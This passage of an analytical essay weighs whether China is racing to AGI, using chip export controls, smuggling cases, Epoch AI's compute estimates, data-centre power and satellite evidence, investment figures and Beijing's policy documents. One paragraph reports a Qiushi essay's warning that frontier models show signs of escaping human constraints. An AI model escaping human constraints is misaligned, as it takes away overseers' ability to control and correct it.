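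After meeting President Xi Jinping later in 2025, President Trump went further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The United States began reviewing H200 applications one by one in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

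The US government approved far more chips than China received. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. But the bureau marked the approvals, which date from December 2025 to May 2026, as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More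 Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would still have customers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime, and issued import licences for the mainland case by case.

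Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the sales on 17 November and said Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia has not published how many H200s it delivered, but the revenue allows a rough estimate. If each cost $25,000 to $30,000, slightly more than an H100 cost in 2024, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000. The true number is lower if the revenue includes other products. Kessler's testimony implies that few chips had arrived before that quarter, so total deliveries were probably under 100,000, roughly a tenth of the number that Washington had approved. It is unclear how many are on the mainland, where the only published count is the 20,000 from August.

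In 2026 the Chinese government gave up some computing power to protect the market for domestic chips, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last for many years. A government making the all-out effort to reach AGI that Aschenbrenner expects of China would probably have taken every H200 it could get.

### Allegations and admissions of smuggling

Most of the known evidence on smuggling comes from two cases, and no court has yet ruled on either. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, an executive of the American server maker Supermicro, and others with diverting Nvidia technology to China. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000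 H100 equivalents. It notes that prosecutors explicitly claim $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, since most of them seem to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This gap is weaker evidence than an intercepted shipment because some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not checked.

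Prosecutors connected the two cases on 8 December 2026, when they added a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had diverted servers to China partly for Megaspeed and its customers (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide the real customers (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). He faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department describes Shao and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as fugitives. Megaspeed is not among the defendants.

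The new charges raise the possibility that Epoch AI counted some servers twice. It had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to buy from other suppliers, but some of the same servers may appear in both. The charges also make it more likely than it seemed in April that the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, because an indictment is better evidence than a gap in inventory.

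The only plea deal Epoch AI cites in its list of cases is that of the company Hao Global, for 1,776 H100s that reached China. That is 0.6% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in the list, and Epoch AI cites no conviction at trial. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the total. The other cases range from one involving about 10,000 H100s and a company called Aperia to one involving a college student with six chips. A broker who called himself William handled an order for 2,400 chips, which was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation.

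### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI used two models to estimate the scale of chip smuggling into China. One starts with chips that left legitimate suppliers, and the other with the traders who sell banned chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the models should give similar totals. Epoch ran each model many times with random values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of the results gives a range.

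The model of diverted chips begins with the alleged 282,000 H100e and makes two corrections:

chips smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

Epoch AI discounts all allegations by about 20% for false or exaggerated reports, then allows for further doubt about individual cases. For example, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

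The detection rate matters far more than these discounts. Epoch AI assumes reporters and investigators have found about 25% of all smuggling, with a 90% range of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI bases its guess partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for drugs because catching one regular chip smuggler can reveal years of past shipments.

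This model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost the whole range comes from a guess about how much of the smuggling investigators detected. At a detection rate of 25%, the median implies that about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e arrived. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had found 10% of the smuggling, or about 165,000 if they had found 80%.

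The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One vendor told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Reporters can find these sellers fairly easily because selling the chips is legal in China and they want customers.

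Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published less about their number. It assumes that each seller handled 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises this rough total to about 145,000 for the year.

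The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI therefore allows for much larger sellers in that period. The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true figure is near the low end, smuggling was a secondary source of computing power and investigators already know about most of it. If it is near the high end, smugglers supplied most of the computing power inside China.

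The combined range is probably too narrow. Its lower end is higher than that of either model because averaging two uncertain estimates cancels out some of their errors. That is reasonable only if the errors are unrelated, but the models share some of their evidence. Several cases appear in both, and Supermicro servers were popular with the sellers that the Financial Times investigated. The figure of 660,000 is still the best available estimate, but a true value of 200,000 would not be very surprising.

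### How other estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria used their estimate for 2024 and ran his own simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 169,000 |
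| Chips in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in both years | | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% range for both years | | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more on the types of chips smuggled than on the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while Zakaria assumes a larger share of older H100s. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular banned chip and the easiest to get, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

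The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. New evidence can also change all three quickly. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. ChinaTalk estimates the amount rented at about one million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. By this estimate, renting is the largest and least certain of China's four sources of compute. The largest item in the estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the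 Malaysian state of Johor. Zakaria also included projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, data centres in America and Europe, and an allowance for undiscovered arrangements. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because long-distance communication adds delay. This objection seems weak, because most training traffic passes between chips in the same data centre, and a team in Beijing only has to send its data and instructions there. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies do train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. A more serious limit is that the million H100e are spread across many sites and owners, so no developer could use them all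 in one run.

The US government restricted this route on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies need a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting requirements.

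The threshold for the data centres is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 has a rating of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work among them. The threshold is less than a tenth the size of GPT-4's training cluster, so the rule covers any cluster that could produce a frontier model.

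The new rule will not immediately remove the million rented H100e. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The penalty the rule names for failing to do so is restrictions on future exports. The bureau also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and an outside inspector may find it hard to tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a language model. The rule covers overseas data centres, so it may not apply to chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

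Morrison Foerster expects disputes over what the rule implies about earlier arrangements, because the rule contains contestable statements about whether those arrangements were legal. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule's details.

### China's total stock

Adding the four sources gives about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
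| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Using Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling instead of Zakaria's raises the total to about three million. Huawei's Ascend chips, many of which contain TSMC processors, make up more than three-quarters of the portion counted as Chinese.

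In a companion article, also in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino approached the question from the demand side, estimating how much work China's chips do and then how many chips that would require. By his estimate, running models for users, companies and the state takes about 237,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) around the clock. Companies that build models into their own software use the most, about 50,000 H100e. Some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000.

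Corvino assumed that chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them. For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one of its models, raised that by half for likely underreporting, and estimated how many such runs all Chinese developers carry out. This came to 298 million hours a year, or 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity. Together, the two uses require a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. He also assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of 2.8 million.

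Zakaria and Corvino worked separately and compared their results only at the end. (Corvino quotes Zakaria's total as 2.7 million.) The match is still weak evidence that the number is right, because Corvino's result depends mainly on the 20% figure, which he based on conversations and other people's guesses. At 30% China would have 1.9 million H100e, and at 10% it would have 5.6 million.

Corvino's last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs, but he divides it by the share of chips that are working. The computing power in use at an average moment, including training, is about 271,000 H100e. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of his result. His count shows that China's known workloads would fit easily within Zakaria's total, but it does little to narrow the range.

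A Chinese government speech, which a reader of Zakaria's article pointed out, allows a partial check of Zakaria's estimate that the chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's estimate, if officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if they were counting eight-bit arithmetic.

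China's stock has grown since then. About 1.1 million H100e from Chinese chipmakers and up to 100,000 from H200s would bring it to roughly four million by the end of 2026, before any new smuggling or renting. Corvino notes that AI use has been growing about fivefold a year worldwide. If use grew that fast in China, his method implies the country would need 11 million H100e by the end of 2026.

### Did the controls fail?

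Critics who say the controls failed have a good case if the aim was to keep America's best chips away from Chinese developers. Smugglers were selling B200s in China within months of the chip's large-scale release, and Chinese companies could legally rent equally good chips in Malaysia. When Washington banned the H20, more than $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in about three months. The US government then approved exports of 879,000 chips, but few arrived, and the main reason seems to be that Beijing resisted.

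The case that the controls worked is that they limited how much compute China obtained. All the compute China had acquired from all sources by spring 2026 equals about six weeks of Nvidia's 2026 shipments. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips under the H200 policy, which suggests that China would have bought far more in a free market, although applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell. Buyers of smuggled chips have also paid between 1.3 and 2 times the normal price in cases where both prices are known, and Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

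A third view, that the controls leaked, fits the record best. Smugglers diverted only a small share of Nvidia's output, but because China had so few chips of its own, smuggled chips supplied between a quarter and a third of the computing power inside the country. By Zakaria's figures, legal gaps in the controls gave China about three times as much compute as smuggling did, through the H800, the H20 and rented data centres. Washington closed each of these gaps one to three years after Chinese companies had begun to use it, and reopened the market for the H20 and H200 in between. The controls reduced China's compute, but they did not stop well-funded Chinese developers from using some of the best chips.

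These routes also change Aschenbrenner's cost calculation. For frontier training, a smuggled Nvidia chip at up to twice the normal price is much better value than Huawei chips at four to five times the cost. Foreign chips gave China roughly three times the compute its own chipmakers alone would have provided, a gain as large as the threefold cost increase he attributed to the controls.

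## Data centres, electricity and state policy as signs of a national effort

Aschenbrenner claimed that electricity and construction, rather than chips, would limit the largest clusters, and that Beijing would make an all-out attempt at AGI once it recognised the stakes. Power stations, buildings, budgets and published plans are evidence for or against these claims.

### Electricity in China and the United States

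Aschenbrenner was right about electricity. China added about 430 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and 540 GW in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. America added 49 GW and 53 GW of large-scale capacity in the same years, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China's additions over those two years equal roughly three-quarters of total American capacity.

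| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 430 GW | 49 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Growth in yearly consumption, 2023 to 2025 | 1.1 trillion kWh | About 0.2 trillion kWh |
| Data centres' share of consumption in 2024 | About 1% | About 4% |

Most of the new capacity in both countries cannot run around the clock. About four-fifths of China's was wind and solar, and about four-fifths of America's was solar panels and batteries. Electricity consumption is a better guide to usable power, and China's grew by five or six times as much as America's. China's increase equals a constant 130 GW, enough for about a hundred sites the size of the largest American AI data centre. Factories, homes and electric cars used that power, so it was not spare, but China can clearly supply large new customers quickly. The last row of the table is derived from estimates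 in the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) and covers data centres of every kind.

### What satellites show at Horinger

The best public evidence of how much of this power reaches AI chips comes from Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that its chips have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power supplied to its computers at 170 megawatts (MW). The American site with the most computing capacity, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.11 million H100 equivalents and 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's Ascend chips need about two and a half times as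 much electricity for the same work.

The estimate starts with cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of the machines, calculated how much heat they could remove and inferred how much power the computers could draw. Horinger has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips, so they left it out. The four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW.

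Satellite images show signs that three of the four buildings are operating. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because the blades move in the brief gap between the satellite recording one colour and the next.

Because a building with enough cooling can still have empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the 286 MW capacity by 76%, the occupancy rate reported for data centres in the Horinger area. This gives about 216 MW, or 170 MW without the building that has not opened yet.

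Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip enters use four months after it is sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the weaker 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. They would be about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, a plausible share for one of its largest sites.

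The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so Horinger could have as much as 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The guess about which chips a site holds is a large source of error. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e (*AI data centers updates*), though its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that Wuhu held only 910Cs, and now thinks it holds a mixture that includes 84,000 of Nvidia's weak H20s.

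The guess could also be too low. If Horinger secretly had Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support computing power equal to about 200,000 H100s, still less than a fifth of Colossus 2's.

At least one known Chinese site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and the chips there may belong to ByteDance. An earlier Epoch AI table gave Alibaba's Zhangbei site about 130,000, but Cottier and Bye do not include Zhangbei among the sites likely to match Horinger.

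| Site | Country | H100e | Power for computers | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | US | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.9 kW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | US | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.8 kW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | US | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.3 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.8 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 53,000 | 197 MW | 3.7 kW |
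| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 48,000 | 118 MW | 2.5 kW |

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest American site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That month it was about 80,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what the Chinese site at Horinger reached two years later. Aschenbrenner had projected a cluster of a million H100 equivalents drawing one gigawatt around 2026. American companies built one on time, and no known Chinese site is close to that size.

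### Why spare power did not become compute

Ulanqab shows that having power for a data centre is different from having the chips to use it. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus there with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million processors. An article in the state-run Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), called it China's largest AI computing park and credited the country's institutional strengths. By November, Epoch AI estimated that 118 MW was in use, about 6% of the plan, with chips equivalent to 48,000 H100s.

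DeepSeek has similar ambitions and wants 1 GW of computing in Ulanqab, Bloomberg reported. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Those chips would have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kW for each 950DT, so 160,000 of them would use less than 0.3 GW. Using the full 1 GW would take about 560,000 chips, well over Huawei's expected output for 2026.

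If each Ascend chip needs 1.5 to 1.8 kW, the 1.5 million that Huawei is making in 2026 need between 2 and 3 GW. In 2025, China added that much generating capacity about every two days. Even allowing for the hours when solar panels and wind turbines are idle, AI chips use a tiny share of the new supply.

Company accounts also suggest that the limit is chips rather than electricity. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had difficulty obtaining AI chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026).

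Power matters more in America because it has more chips to run. The 5.9 million chips that Nvidia expects to ship in 2026 will need at least 12 GW worldwide if each uses about 2 kW, as at Colossus 2. SpaceX powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Aschenbrenner recommended this combination of natural gas and easier permitting, and so far it has kept the largest American sites growing.

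Analysts disagree about what limits the industry as a whole. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, argues that the constraint has moved from chips to power, land, cooling, permits and debt. Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by Longport, thinks it is moving back to chip and memory factories as builders solve their power problems. Both could be right about America at different times, but in either case China is short of the chips it cannot buy freely.

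Cheap electricity does not make up for this. Data centres in Hohhot pay about a third of the Beijing price for electricity, but Sean Starrs points out in *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) that energy costs are tiny compared with what American companies spend on infrastructure. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. Powering its computers for a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $600 million, less than 2% of the construction cost. Starrs also notes that slower Chinese chips use more power, which offsets part of the lower price.

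China's power advantage would start to matter if its chip supply grew about tenfold. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. They would need 25 to 38 GW at Horinger's current efficiency, or 44 to 66 GW at that of the next building there, which uses about 3.6 kW per H100 equivalent. Later chips should be more efficient. Even 66 GW is close to one year's growth in China's average electricity use at the recent pace, while 25 GW is more than twice one year's growth in America's. Aschenbrenner's prediction could therefore come true around 2030, but only if Chinese companies solve their memory problem on the most favourable schedule.

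American exports could bring that date forward. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres. Figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* imply that a 400 MW data centre can hold about 237,000 H200s, so three million would need about 5 GW. That is a tenth of the generating capacity America added in 2025 and 1% of what China added.

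Without such imports, the known projects will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects the VNET site to reach 388,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million by early 2027.

### Spending and revenue

Chinese companies are investing heavily, though not by American standards. Rhodium Group studied 13 listed Chinese companies, including internet groups, telecoms operators and AI developers. It expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025.

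| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| AI infrastructure or data-centre investment, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of leading AI developers, mid-2026 | $10.7 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Free cash flow of large technology companies, 2025 | About $25 billion | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow of the same companies, first half of 2026 | About −$2 billion | $14 billion |

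The first row, from *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), makes China look weaker than it is, because private investment excludes state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. The infrastructure figures are more relevant to compute, and they show a narrowing gap. BOFIT (2026), a weekly review by the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate that American data-centre investment was about ten times China's in 2025 and is about six times China's in 2026. But a dollar spent on Ascend chips for training buys much less computing power than a dollar spent on Nvidia chips, so the gap in new compute is wider than the gap in spending.

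Chinese developers' low revenue may make the spending hard to sustain. The Chinese total covers seven developers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, while the American total covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that a separate count by Epoch AI also put the combined revenue of six Chinese companies at about 10% of the two American companies'. ByteDance had the highest revenue of the Chinese companies, at about $4 billion a year, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to advertising and other business.

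A government research institute valued China's whole AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is more than 16 times what the leading developers earn, so it cannot be revenue from models alone.

Chinese developers earn little partly because they give their models away. When Zhipu released the weights of a new model in August 2026, competitors began selling access to it within hours. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, 张 reports. Customers spend heavily on DeepSeek's models, but only about 8% of the money goes to DeepSeek. Open models help AI spread through the economy but leave their makers with less money for the next large training run.

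DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." Stan reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably limit China more than export controls in the long run. For 2025 and 2026, the evidence suggests that access to chips was the tighter limit, because Chinese AI companies could find investors. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as much as in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its yearly revenue and Anthropic at 21 times. Investors may not stay this generous, as China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and November.

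The state supplies a good deal of the money but directs much of it to hardware. State funds and related bodies provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers they provided 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, added another 14%. Rhodium Group expects any larger state programme to stay focused on chips rather than on the companies that train frontier models. This spending suits a government that wants independence from American suppliers. It would also help a later attempt at AGI, but it does little to bring one about by 2027.

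### What Beijing's documents ask for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its main AI policy, "AI Plus", asking ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The headline targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy also supports better models and more computing power, but sets no date or budget for AGI.

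The government's work report for 2026 announced new "hyperscale" computing clusters and coordinated planning of computing and electricity, Global Times reports. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, cited estimates that the national computing network will attract 4 trillion yuan ($593 billion) of direct investment between 2026 and 2030. American companies will spend more than that on data centres in 2026 alone.

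The state also disperses computing power through a programme called "East Data, West Compute", which steers data centres to eight hubs, many of them in western regions with cheap energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's target as 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of national capacity by 2025, spread over many centres. A government trying to train the world's largest model would care more about one very large site than about a national total.

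Two publications from November 2026 show that Beijing has noticed the dangers of advanced AI. On 3 November the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

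The Qiushi essay makes it harder to defend Aschenbrenner's forecast by saying that Beijing has not yet "woken up". The party's journal now discusses the intelligence explosion, which he thought would make a lead decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic also now earn over $100 billion a year together, one of the commercial signals he expected to alert governments. Beijing's published response so far is regulation, wider use of AI and support for domestic chips.

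An essay in a party journal is not a decision by the leadership, however, and a government can warn about a technology while pursuing it, as American AI companies do. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that the party might stifle AI because it felt threatened, but companies are doubling their investment, which suggests that the party is not stifling them.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a detailed case that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. He argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one developer to match the Americans. He expected Beijing to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more. He also saw preparations in the bureaucracy. The party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who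 leads it, also leads the group that directs semiconductor policy.

Harithas was right that China could assemble 100,000 chips in one place, since Horinger holds about that many. He also thought China could probably match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips or more, but no known Chinese site has done so. The state also has not put its chips under one developer. Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Envision are building separate sites, mostly for their own businesses.

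Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, takes the opposite view in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that American companies and commentators built up the story of a race to AGI with little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win one. He worries that the story could become true if the US government believes it and starts racing, which would give the Chinese government a reason to race too.

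Other analyses describe a contest over the use of AI. An analysis in Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese companies are "industrializing the use of AI" instead of trying to win at the frontier, because they have less capital, fewer chips and smaller profits at home. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a strategy in which cheap open models spread through factories and robotics, and the data from that use improves later products. This strategy is still a serious challenge to the United States, but it differs from the one the commission had in mind when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

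In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Readers who expect a race tend to choose the first meaning, but the phrase alone doesn't show which one the Politburo intended.

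Much of the disagreement comes from treating Chinese companies and the Chinese state as one actor. Some of the companies want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner predicted a government programme on a scale that companies could not manage alone. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports official warnings about data centres without enough demand, which would be surprising from a government running such a programme. Beijing also limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers.

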